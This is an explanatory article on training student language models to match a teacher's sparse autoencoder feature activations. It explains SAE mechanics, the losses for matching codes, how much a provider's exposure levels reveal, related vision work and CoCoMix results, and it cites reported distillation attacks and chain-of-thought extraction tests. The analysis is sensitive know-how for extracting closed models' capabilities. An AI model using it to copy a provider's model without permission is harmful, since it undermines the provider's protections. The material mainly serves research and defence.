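# Sparse autoencoder feature activations as a training target for student models

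## What are sparse autoencoder activations, and how could outsiders come to have them?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts each snapshot of that activity into a short list of active units, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in code, or a flattering tone. Interpretability researchers developed the tool to study what goes on inside language models. The lists also provide a compact record of what a model computed at each word, and a second model could learn to predict them.

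Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the outputs or internal states of another, the teacher. If a company showed outsiders the autoencoder's lists for a closed model (one whose weights it keeps private), they could use those lists as a distillation target. No published study appears to have done this with a closed frontier model, so the evidence has to come from work on smaller, more open models.

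### The residual stream and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector that every layer adds to, and this running total is called the residual stream. A raw activation, written h, is the residual stream vector for one token at one layer, and it consists of d numbers.

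Researchers have to choose which layer or layers to take h from. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, looking for one rich in features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) covers all the layers of the small Pythia models with one autoencoder. Raw activations from any layer take up a lot of storage. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire says it needed about 33 terabytes, after compression, to store activations from one layer of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking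 for 3 billion tokens, which works out at roughly 11 kilobytes per token.

The individual numbers in h rarely mean anything on their own. Templeton and colleagues start from two hypotheses. The first is that the model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the d-dimensional space, so a feature is present to the extent that h points along its direction. The second, called superposition, is that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

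A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that a model can keep all its features separate if it represents no more features than it has dimensions. Beyond that number, the feature vectors must overlap, as they do in superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied this overlap in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using a very small network that compresses many features into a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct them. Features in such a network can occupy fractions of a dimension, and when the network packs them efficiently, the fractions add up to the number of dimensions. The overlap is tolerable when features are sparse, because the few present at any moment seldom interfere with one another. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that the toy network's capacity grows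 as its features become sparser.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If h is a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a very large stock, then it should be possible to learn the stock and to work out, for each token, which few directions went into the sum. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It has m internal units, called latents, with m much larger than d, and it works in three steps:

a = E h + b

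z = σ(a)

ĥ = D z + c

The encoder, the matrix E with its bias b, turns the d numbers of h into a vector a of m pre-activations, one for each latent. This vector is dense, meaning nearly all its entries are nonzero. The function σ then sets most of them to zero, producing the sparse code z. The decoder, D with its bias c, adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value, to give ĥ, an approximation of h. These directions are the columns of D, and together they form the dictionary. The reconstruction error is the part of h that ĥ does not reproduce.

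The support of the sparse code is the set of active latents, without their values. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, and a feature is the concept or direction in the language model that people take the latent to represent, although many papers use "feature" for both.

Sparse autoencoder designs differ mainly in their activation function, σ. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compares the main options. ReLU, the oldest, replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ, sets pre-activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

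The choice of activation function matters when z is used as a training target. Under TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' pre-activations on the same token, whereas under ReLU or JumpReLU it depends only on the latent's own. TopK also activates k latents even on tokens that carry little information, so some may be active only to bring the count to k. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this constraint by fixing only the average number of active latents per token. At an average of 32, its variant reconstructed activations better than plain TopK in both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

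Training adjusts E, D and the biases so as to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The reconstruction term is the squared length of the error. The sparsity term S penalises codes that aren't sparse, and the constant λ sets how heavily. ReLU autoencoders normally use the L1 norm for S, which is the sum of the latent values, because it gives training a smooth slope to follow. But the L1 norm penalises the size of the values as well as their number, so it pulls every value towards zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly. That number does not change smoothly as a threshold moves, so they use the pre-activations close to the threshold to estimate how the expected loss would change. TopK needs no sparsity term because k fixes the number of active latents.

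Some latents, called dead latents, never activate. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in a 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, partly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. A student might therefore have to predict fewer latents than a dictionary contains.

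### A worked example

Suppose a raw activation has three numbers and an autoencoder has six latents, with one dictionary direction pointing each way along each axis. Latent 1, which people have labelled "bridges", points along (1, 0, 0), and latent 2, "source code", points along (−1, 0, 0). Latents 3 and 4, "arithmetic" and "French text", point up and down the second axis, and latents 5 and 6, "anger" and "legal wording", do the same on the third. Six features can share three dimensions this way as long as opposite features rarely occur together. If a token involved bridges and source code equally, they would cancel to zero on the first axis, and no autoencoder could distinguish that token from one that involved neither.

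Suppose the encoder is the transpose of the decoder and all biases are zero. Each pre-activation then measures how far h extends in that latent's direction. A token in a French sentence about a bridge might have h = (2.0, −1.5, 0.1). Its six pre-activations are 2.0, −2.0, −1.5, 1.5, 0.1 and −0.1.

ReLU leaves three latents active: "bridges" at 2.0, "French text" at 1.5 and "anger" at 0.1. The last is probably noise. TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both remove it, giving the sparse code z = (2.0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0), whose support is latents 1 and 4. The decoder then computes 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, −1, 0) = (2.0, −1.5, 0). The reconstruction error is (0, 0, 0.1), with a squared length of 0.01.

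A ReLU autoencoder can also remove the stray "anger", but only by lowering its encoder bias to −0.1, which reduces the two real features to 1.9 and 1.4 and raises the squared error to 0.03. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.2, the total loss is still lower for these understated values (0.69) than for the accurate ones (0.71). If the penalty is instead on the number of active features, the accurate values have the lower loss (0.41 against 0.43). A student trained on the ReLU autoencoder's activations would learn the understated values.

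### Distillation, and where sparse codes would fit

The most familiar kind of distillation requires only what a model gives its users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as training a secondary model on an originator's outputs so that it learns the originator's knowledge and capabilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* includes in these outputs the teacher's reasoning and its judgments about which answers are better, as well as its final answers.

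Access to the teacher's output probabilities gives the student a richer training signal. At every position, the teacher gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The student then learns which token the teacher gave the highest probability and how close the alternatives came. In hidden-state distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's hidden state h at some layer, using a learned linear map if the two models' vectors differ in length.

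The encoder computes a sparse code from the hidden state h. The student would receive this code as a few numbered latents with their strengths, without whatever information in h the dictionary failed to capture. In the three Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing.

Distillation from ordinary outputs already happens at scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million more exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) later cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers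 harvest by around 90 to 99%.

### Five levels of exposure

How useful a sparse code is to an outsider depends on how much of it the provider shows and on whether the provider also publishes the autoencoder's weights. Each level below adds to the one before. The right-hand column applies each level to the worked example, with the JumpReLU threshold of 0.5.

| Exposure level | What outsiders have for each token | In the example |
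|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels of the active features only | "bridges", "French text" |
| 2 | The support | Latents 1 and 4 |
| 3 | The support and the values | Latent 1 at 2.0, latent 4 at 1.5 |
| 4 | The same, with the decoder published | Also the approximation ĥ = (2.0, −1.5, 0) |
| 5 | The same, with the encoder published too | Also exact values for the first two numbers of h, and limits of −0.5 and 0.5 on the third |

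Labels are a weaker signal than the support because they are interpretations added afterwards. Two latents can have nearly the same label, and some have no good label. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that many of the features found were still difficult to interpret, with no clear pattern to when they activated. A student needs only a latent's number, which identifies the latent whether or not anybody understands it.

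At level 3 the outsider has the whole sparse code but can't map it into the teacher's activation space. With the decoder, anyone can do this by computing ĥ. Publishing the encoder reveals more about h on the tokens already shown. Each active value gives an exact linear equation in h, and each inactive latent shows that some combination of the numbers in h stayed below a threshold. If the model is closed, the outsider still can't encode new text, because that requires the teacher's raw activations.

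Dense pre-activations, which a provider might think of as "feature scores", are the autoencoder's values before the step that discards information. In the example, they are six numbers that depend on three unknowns, so anyone who has the encoder can solve for h exactly, including the 0.1 that the sparse code dropped. The same holds for a full-sized autoencoder as long as its encoder does not collapse any direction of h and the provider does not round the scores too coarsely. Under those conditions, releasing pre-activations is close to releasing the raw activation.

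The levels don't specify whose text the codes describe. A student needs codes for a large body of text, preferably text that its trainer chose. Codes for a fixed set of passages that the provider picked are much less useful, even if they are complete.

### What providers have shown so far

In the spring of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outsiders see some of the features inside closed models. In May, Templeton and colleagues published their Claude 3 Sonnet results with a browser where readers can click a feature's identifier to see passages that activate it, with each token shaded by activation strength. For example, one of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. Because the model is proprietary, the team did not report its size, left the units off certain plots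 and used a simplified tokenizer in the publication. The simplified tokenizer would hinder anyone trying to train on the passages, since a per-token target is hard to use without the true token boundaries.

OpenAI followed on 6 June with a public viewer for the 16 million latents of its GPT-4 autoencoder. The viewer likewise shows documents where each latent activates. Gao and colleagues released the weights of their autoencoders only for GPT-2 small, an open model.

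Neither viewer fits neatly on the scale of exposure levels. Both show activation strengths, which belong to level 3, but they organise them by latent, not by token. A visitor can see that one latent was active at a given word, but not the dozens or hundreds of others that were active there too. A scraper would have to find the same passage under every one of those latents to assemble the full code for a single token, and a viewer that shows a limited sample for each latent may not include it. The viewers therefore offer only incomplete training targets, on text that the provider chose.

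Goodfire's Ember came much closer to what a distiller would want. Launched in December 2024, it was a hosted interface to two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Customers could extract feature activations from their own data and compute with them. In Goodfire's demonstration, a small decision tree classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using just three features of the 8B model ("partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion"). The result is modest, but the tree was a second model trained on sparse autoencoder activations obtained through a commercial interface, which amounts to level 3 on text of the customer's choosing. It was only a classifier, and the teacher's weights were public, so the demonstration falls well short of distilling a closed language model.

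McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* describes a moderation system that removed features associated with harmful or explicit content from the interface, though safety researchers could ask for access to them. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that approximately 30% of features were removed for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, including dead latents. A student trained on moderated activations would receive no signal from the features that concerned the provider.

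In January 2025 Goodfire released the autoencoders themselves, which moved the two Llama models to level 5. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives their L0 as 121 for the larger model at layer 50 and 91 for the smaller model at layer 19. Because Llama's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware could already compute h for any text and train an autoencoder on it, as Goodfire later did with Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface and the release therefore revealed little that was secret. By February 2026 the company had deprecated the demonstration interface and the API.

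Existing methods would be enough to offer the same service for a closed model. Laboratories can build the autoencoders. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a TopK autoencoder with k = 64 for GPT-4o, trained on the base model's activations and then fine-tuned on the chat version's. Ember showed that a company can return features on demand for a 70-billion-parameter model. A provider might even have reason to publish per-token codes, since they could serve as proof of which model it ran.

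Companies otherwise have an incentive to keep sparse codes secret. OpenAI withholds its models' chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps a model generates before answering, because those steps can contain information that the answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable as training data. It reports that in an internal test, automated attackers trying to recover this reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Sparse codes also record intermediate work, so a company that protects its models' chain-of-thought would probably want to know how much a student could learn from sparse codes before publishing any.

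## How can a student be trained to match a sparse code?

To train a student on a teacher's sparse codes, an outsider runs the student on the same text the codes were computed from. At each token, the student has its own hidden state, s, usually of a different length from the teacher's h. A small trainable layer converts s into a form that can be compared with the teacher's code, and a loss measures the difference. Training adjusts both the layer and the student to reduce that loss, normally alongside the ordinary next-token prediction loss.

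### Four losses

The most direct approach gives the student a linear head that turns s into m numbers, ẑ = P s + q, and averages the squared differences from the teacher's code:

L_code = (1/m) Σᵢ (ẑᵢ − zᵢ)²

This loss needs the latents' values, so it requires exposure level 3.

At level 2 the trainer has only the support and can treat the task as classification. A softmax turns the head's outputs into probabilities p that add up to 1 across all m latents. The loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over the set A of active latents:

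L_support = −(1/|A|) Σ_{i∈A} log pᵢ

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) applies this loss to latents selected for their influence on the teacher's next-token prediction. The head's probabilities always add up to 1, so they rank the latents but don't show how many are active. That hardly matters for a TopK code, which always has k active latents. In JumpReLU codes the number varies, so a separate yes-or-no prediction for each latent is a better fit. A trainer with only labels (level 1) could use those as the classes instead, but would have to merge latents that have the same label.

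If the provider has published the decoder (level 4), the trainer can decode z and train the student to match the result:

L_dec = ‖W s + v − (D z + c)‖²

W and v map the student's state to d numbers. This is ordinary hidden-state distillation, except that the target is the approximation ĥ instead of h.

The encoder (level 5) allows a comparison in the other direction. The trainer passes the student's projected state through the teacher's encoder and compares the two codes:

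L_enc = ‖σ(E(W s + v) + b) − z‖²

The encoder stays frozen because training could otherwise make the codes agree by changing the encoder. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of this loss to keep a single model's features stable while it learns new tasks.

The last two losses also need far fewer extra parameters. If both models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has 131,072 latents, the matrix W has about 17 million entries and P has about 537 million. A head the size of P could have as many parameters as a small student.

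### The imbalance between zeros and active latents

Suppose 114 of those 131,072 latents are active on a typical token, so under 0.1% of the coordinates are nonzero. If the active values are around 1, a head that always outputs zeros has learned nothing about the teacher, but it is exactly right on 99.9% of coordinates and has an average squared error of only about 0.0009.

Multiplying the loss by a large constant doesn't help, because the balance between active and inactive latents stays the same. An error of 0.03 on every inactive latent adds as much to the loss as missing all 114 active ones. Much of the training signal therefore goes into keeping about 131,000 outputs close to zero.

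Squared error also rewards hedging, because the prediction that minimises it is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If a latent has a 20% chance of being active at 2.0 and is otherwise zero, the best output is 0.4. A student that can't tell which of several latents is active will do best by giving all of them small values.

Cross-entropy on the support avoids the worst of this. Only active latents appear in the sum, and inactive ones affect the loss only by taking probability away from them. A head that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 11.8 (the natural logarithm of 131,072), and a perfect one has a loss of 4.7 (the logarithm of 114). Another option is to compute squared error on the active latents alone, but then the student can activate any number of wrong latents without penalty.

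### An example with six latents

The choice of loss can decide which of two students looks better. In the earlier example's six-latent dictionary, the teacher's code for a token in an angry code comment might be (0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0), with "source code" at 2 and "anger" at 1. Student A outputs (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), which matches "source code" exactly but misses "anger". Student B outputs (0.4, 1.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), which is roughly right on both but slightly activates the other four latents.

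| Measure | Student A | Student B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 1.00 | 0.96 | B |
| Mean squared error on active latents | 0.50 | 0.16 | B |
| Cross-entropy on the support | 1.52 | 1.44 | B |
| F1 on the support | 0.67 | 0.50 | A |
| Squared error after decoding | 1.00 | 1.28 | A |

In the cross-entropy row, the outputs are used as the inputs to the softmax. F1 combines precision (the share of the student's active latents that are correct) with recall (the share of the teacher's active latents that the student also activates), and higher is better. Student A has perfect precision and a recall of one half. Student B activates both of the teacher's latents, but only a third of its active latents are correct.

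Decoding favours A because the dictionary has opposite directions. B's stray 0.4 on "bridges" cancels part of its 1.6 on "source code", and its 0.4 on "legal wording" cancels most of its "anger". In a real dictionary, decoding can also penalise an error less than comparing codes does. If two latents have nearly the same direction and the student activates the wrong one, the decoded vector barely changes, but a classification loss counts the choice as entirely wrong.

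The ranking also depends on how the trainer processes the outputs before scoring them. If the trainer keeps only B's two largest values, as TopK would, B has exactly the right support and its squared error falls to 0.32. B then beats A on F1 and after decoding as well. A trainer should therefore apply the teacher's zeroing step before measuring how well a student reproduces the support.

### The gradient problem

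When the training loss includes the encoder's zeroing step, as L_enc does, the student gets no gradient from the latents that are set to zero. Suppose student A's projected state is (−2.0, 0, 0.1) and the encoder uses a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5. The pre-activation for "anger" is 0.1, so the encoder sets it to zero, although the teacher's value is 1. Increasing the pre-activation to 0.11 would still give zero, so the gradient for that latent is zero and the error does not train the student to activate it. The same thing happens to negative pre-activations under ReLU and to every latent outside the top k under TopK. L_code and L_support use a linear head, so they have no zeroing step between the student and the loss.

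Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing pre-activations. Their loss has a squared-error term for latents that were active in the reference code and a cosine term for the direction of the whole pre-activation vector. An outsider with the encoder and sparse codes could compute the first term, because ReLU and JumpReLU leave active values unchanged. The cosine term requires the teacher's dense pre-activations, which can reveal h almost completely.

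The squared-error term places no constraint on inactive latents. This suits Zhang and colleagues, whose model needs spare features for new tasks, but someone copying a teacher would want to penalise false activations. With the encoder's thresholds θ, and with a = E(W s + v) + b as the student's pre-activations, a trainer could use:

L = Σ_{i∈A} (aᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σ_{i∉A} max(0, aᵢ − θᵢ)²

The second sum is zero as long as each inactive latent stays below its threshold. Both missing and spurious latents now produce a gradient, and the trainer needs nothing beyond level 5.

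### Sparse Representation Matching

Researchers in computer vision faced the same choice of losses before sparse autoencoders became common in work on language models. In *Knowledge Distillation By Sparse Representation Matching*, Tran, Gabbouj and Iosifidis (2021) trained small image classifiers on sparse codes from larger ones. Their models are convolutional networks, which turn an image into a grid of positions with a vector at each. The vector t at one position plays the same role as h for a token.

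The method starts by learning a dictionary for a chosen layer of the teacher. It has more directions than t has numbers, and it approximates t as follows:

t ≈ Σ_{m∈top k} κ(t, d_m) d_m, where κ(t, d) = sigmoid(t·d + c)

The function κ measures how similar t is to each dictionary direction on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the k most similar directions enter the sum, each multiplied by its similarity. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the squared reconstruction error. This amounts to a TopK sparse autoencoder that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.

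Tran and colleagues decided against training the student to reproduce these codes exactly. They argue that this would be too restrictive because it would fix the absolute value of every point in a high-dimensional space, but they don't report an experiment that tests the claim. They extract two simpler kinds of label from the codes instead.

The pixel-level label is the index of the strongest direction at each position, which the student predicts with a cross-entropy loss. The image-level label is the teacher's sparse code averaged over all positions, which the student matches with binary cross-entropy. The pixel-level label exposes less of the teacher's code than the support (the set of active directions) would, while the image-level label requires the activation values as well.

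The student has its own dictionary, with as many directions as the teacher's, but its vectors are sized to fit its own layer. The student's direction 12, for example, learns to respond wherever the teacher's direction 12 is strongest. The two models can therefore use vectors of different sizes, but their grids must have the same height and width.

Training has three steps:

1. Learn the teacher's dictionary.
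2. Train the student and its dictionary to predict both kinds of label.
3. Train the student further with standard distillation from the teacher's output probabilities.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the teacher had 7.1 million parameters and reached 75.09% accuracy. The student, which had 2.2 million parameters and a different architecture, reached 67.64% without a teacher, 73.27% with standard distillation and 74.73% with Sparse Representation Matching. Five other methods gave accuracies between 70.39% and 72.70%, including 72.03% for FitNet, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's raw features.

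The comparison with standard distillation somewhat favors the new method, which had 160 extra training epochs in step 2. FitNet had the same extra phase, so it is a fairer comparison. Tran and colleagues also compared these two methods before step 3. FitNet was slightly ahead, at 69.95% against 69.10%, when they froze the student's features and trained only a final classifier, but the sparse method was ahead, at 71.99% against 68.06%, when they then trained the whole network on the ordinary labels. The sparse labels seem to have given the student a better starting point for further training, but not better features at that stage.

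Neither kind of label was enough alone. The student reached 73.16% with only pixel-level labels, about the same as standard distillation, and 53.50% with only image-level labels, well below the student that had no teacher. Changing the dictionary's size and k mattered less, with accuracy staying between 73.71% and 74.73%.

The largest gains came when training data was scarce. Tran and colleagues took a teacher trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and distilled it into two students on five specialised datasets. With the full training sets, their method had the highest average accuracy in six of the ten student-dataset pairs. With five images per class, it was best in all ten. On a dataset of faces, one student reached 29.31% accuracy with their method and 11.49% with the next-best method.

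On ImageNet itself, the advantage nearly disappeared. The sparse method, trained for 100 epochs plus 80 in step 2, had an error rate of 28.79%. The best competitor on the same schedule had an error rate of 28.84%, and a contrastive method trained for 110 epochs had one of 28.62%.

These experiments differ greatly from distilling a closed language model, because the researchers had the teacher's weights, trained the dictionary on its raw features and used its output probabilities in the final stage. The experiments do show that a student can learn from simplified sparse labels even when its architecture differs from the teacher's.

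### Related work in vision

An earlier method comes closer to testing whether exact matching is too restrictive. *QuEST* (Jain, Gidaris and colleagues, 2019) groups the teacher's feature vectors into clusters, called visual words, and trains the student to predict the word at each position. This is like a sparse code with a single active latent. Predicting words worked better than directly regressing the teacher's raw features at the same layer for all six pairs of teacher and smaller student, by 0.28 to 3.27 percentage points. It worked better in only three of five cases when teacher and student had identical architectures, which gave the student the capacity to copy the features exactly. A soft assignment, with about 99.6% of the probability on the closest word, worked better than a hard one, so the small remaining probabilities may carry useful information.

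Discrete targets later became part of pretraining. In *BEiT v2*, Peng, Dong and colleagues (2022) converted each image patch's features from OpenAI's image model CLIP into one of 8,192 codes. They then hid about 40% of the patches and trained a new model to predict the missing codes. After 300 epochs, the base-size model reached 85.0% on ImageNet, compared with 84.4% for MVP, a method that also combines masking with distillation.

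Their tests also suggest that a dictionary shouldn't be chosen by reconstruction error alone. A deeper decoder reduced the error from 0.145 to 0.136, but the share of codes in use fell from 95% to 77%. The accuracy of a simple classifier on the resulting model's frozen features dropped from 77.9% to 63.0%, although accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed. A deep decoder can probably make up for uninformative codes by doing more of the reconstruction itself. A standard sparse autoencoder has a linear decoder, which can't compensate this way, but its reconstruction error still doesn't measure how much a student could learn from the codes.

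*Highly Constrained Coded Aperture Imaging Systems Design Via a Knowledge Distillation Approach* (Suarez-Rodriguez, Jacome and Arguello, 2024) makes the most direct comparison between sparse and dense targets, on the much smaller problem of reconstructing 32 × 32 images of clothing from a limited number of measurements. Sparse teacher features gave better reconstructions than dense ones at four of five compression levels, by up to 4.5 decibels, but were 0.1 decibels worse at the most severe level. The sparse features came from a thresholding step inside the teacher, and the loss compared patterns of similarity between processing stages, not the codes themselves.

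The imbalance problem also arises in video compression. *KD-NVC* (2026) points out that standard distillation losses treat all locations alike and so do not account for the sparsity of the features. It trains the student to match how the teacher distributes energy across channels and patches. Like the other vision methods here, it replaces exact matching of feature values with a simpler target. A language model's code, with around 100 active latents per token, contains much more detail than any of these targets, and the vision results do not show how much of that detail a student can use.

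### Tokenizers, layers and latent numbers

All four losses require the trainer to pair each of the teacher's codes with one of the student's hidden states. If the models have different tokenizers, some codes may have no matching state. For example, the teacher might split "microscope" into "micro" and "scope", while the student splits it into "mic" and "roscope". In a language model that processes text from left to right, a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. The trainer can therefore pair codes with states wherever a teacher token and a student token end at the same character, here the end of the word, and discard the rest.

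Another option is to combine the codes for all the tokens in a word. Jain and colleagues faced a similar mismatch when the teacher's grid was finer than the student's, and they averaged the teacher's features before assigning visual words. An outsider who lacks the raw activations can only average the finished codes, and the average for a three-token word can have up to three times as many active latents as a single token's code.

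The provider chooses which of the teacher's layers the codes come from, and this choice can greatly change how sparse the target is. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained with the same sparsity penalty at three layers of Pythia-410M. About 250 latents were active per token at layers 12 and 16, but about 7,400 were active at layer 8, roughly seven times the 1,024 numbers in the raw activation. The penalty would need to be tuned separately for each layer before the codes could serve as compact targets.

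The trainer still has to choose which of the student's layers to apply the loss to. There must be enough layers before that point to compute the features and enough after it to use them. In one of Jain and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.10% with the loss at the last feature layer and 74.16% with it one stage earlier. But classifiers need little processing after their last features, so this result may not apply to language models.

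A latent's index can serve as a training target without a label, but only if it means the same thing throughout the training data. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that learned features are often redundant and vary between training runs and sparsity levels. They ran seven cycles of training and selection on Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, and found a core of only 197 that were selected repeatedly. They selected the smallest set that accounted for a fixed share of the influence on next-token loss, so features outside the core may also be stable.

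If a provider replaced its autoencoder halfway through an outsider's data collection, the old and new codes would be incompatible, and the student would need a new head for the second batch. A provider could create the same problem deliberately by shuffling the latent numbers for each request. Customers could still read the labels, but the numbers would be useless as classification targets, and the outsider would have to train the student on the labels instead.

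## Have students learned from sparse features, and did these beat other targets?

Small language models have learned from a teacher's sparse features, and in a direct comparison they did slightly better than models trained on the teacher's output probabilities. Tack and colleagues made this comparison using their method, Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their teacher was small and open, though, and they chose the features using information that a list of active latents doesn't contain. Two other methods, SAE-FD and Resa, also use sparse autoencoders to train language models, but SAE-FD compares dense pre-activations and Resa doesn't compare the two models' features.

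### How CoCoMix trains a student

The teacher is GPT-2, an open OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Tack and colleagues applied an existing open-source TopK autoencoder to its sixth layer, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token. The students have 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters. They use GPT-2's tokenizer, so every code has a matching student state. They train from scratch on OpenWebText, a public corpus that resembles GPT-2's own training data.

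For each token, CoCoMix turns four latents into labels. The most active latents would be the obvious choice, but a latent can be strongly active without affecting what the teacher predicts next. Tack and colleagues therefore rank latents by an attribution score, which estimates how much each one influences the prediction:

rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ

Here ℓ is the teacher's loss on the true next token when the decoded code ĥ replaces h. The derivative measures how fast this loss changes with the latent's value, and multiplying it by the pre-activation aᵢ gives a linear estimate of the latent's total effect.

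In the earlier French sentence about a bridge, "bridges" was active at 2.0 and "French text" at 1.5. Suppose the next word is "la", and the loss changes by 0.8 for each unit of "French text" but 0.1 for each unit of "bridges". The scores are then 1.2 in size for "French text" and 0.2 for "bridges", so "French text" ranks higher even though it is less active.

The formula uses pre-activations, so it can select a latent that TopK has set to zero, which would not appear in a published sparse code. Taken literally, the formula also gives the highest scores to active latents that increase the loss by making the true next token less likely. Its sign may be a notation error, since Tack and colleagues describe the selected latents as the most influential.

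A linear head on the student then predicts the four labels. It reads the hidden state at layer 4 of 8 in the smallest student and at layer 6 of 24 in the other two. The loss is the cross-entropy on the support, with the set I of selected latents in place of all the active ones. It joins the ordinary next-token loss with a weight of 0.1:

L = −log q(next token) − 0.1 × ¼ Σ_{i∈I} log pᵢ

where q is the student's distribution over tokens and p is the head's distribution over latents.

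Finally, the student keeps the largest of the head's outputs, compresses them into a single vector with a learned linear map, and inserts that vector into the sequence after the token's hidden state. The later layers process the hidden states and the inserted vectors together, so the predicted features can directly affect the next-token prediction. After training, the student runs without the teacher or the autoencoder.

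### Results against output probabilities

Tack and colleagues compared CoCoMix with plain next-token training and with logit distillation, which adds a loss on GPT-2's output probabilities, also weighted at 0.1, to the next-token loss. Every student in the table trained on 20 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over five tests of common sense and simple science.

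| Measure | Student | Next token | Logit distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText perplexity | 69M | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| OpenWebText perplexity | 386M | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| OpenWebText perplexity | 1.38B | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 69M | 107.6 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 386M | 26.3 | 24.6 | 19.3 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 1.38B | 16.6 | 16.6 | 15.4 |
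| WikiText-103 perplexity | 69M | 52.3 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| WikiText-103 perplexity | 386M | 29.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| WikiText-103 perplexity | 1.38B | 25.0 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Average perplexity | 69M | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| Average perplexity | 386M | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Average perplexity | 1.38B | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 69M | 42.7 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 386M | 46.8 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
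| Average accuracy (%) | 1.38B | 48.7 | 49.1 | 49.7 |

CoCoMix has the best averages at every size. The parameter counts include its prediction head, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the smallest student's parameters. The baselines match these counts by using wider layers. But most of the margins are small, and the published table gives one value per setting with no measure of spread, so a difference of 0.1 points in accuracy could easily be chance.

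CoCoMix's largest advantage over logit distillation is at 386 million parameters, and about nine-tenths of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The two methods tie on WikiText-103. CoCoMix's gains over next-token training on OpenWebText are smaller but more consistent, with perplexity 2.4 to 2.8% lower at all three sizes.

Tack and colleagues also trained students on 200 billion tokens. The 1.38-billion-parameter CoCoMix student matched the final perplexity of next-token training with about 43 billion (21.5%) fewer tokens. This is the paper's most prominent result, but the comparison doesn't include logit distillation, so it isn't evidence that features are a better target than output probabilities.

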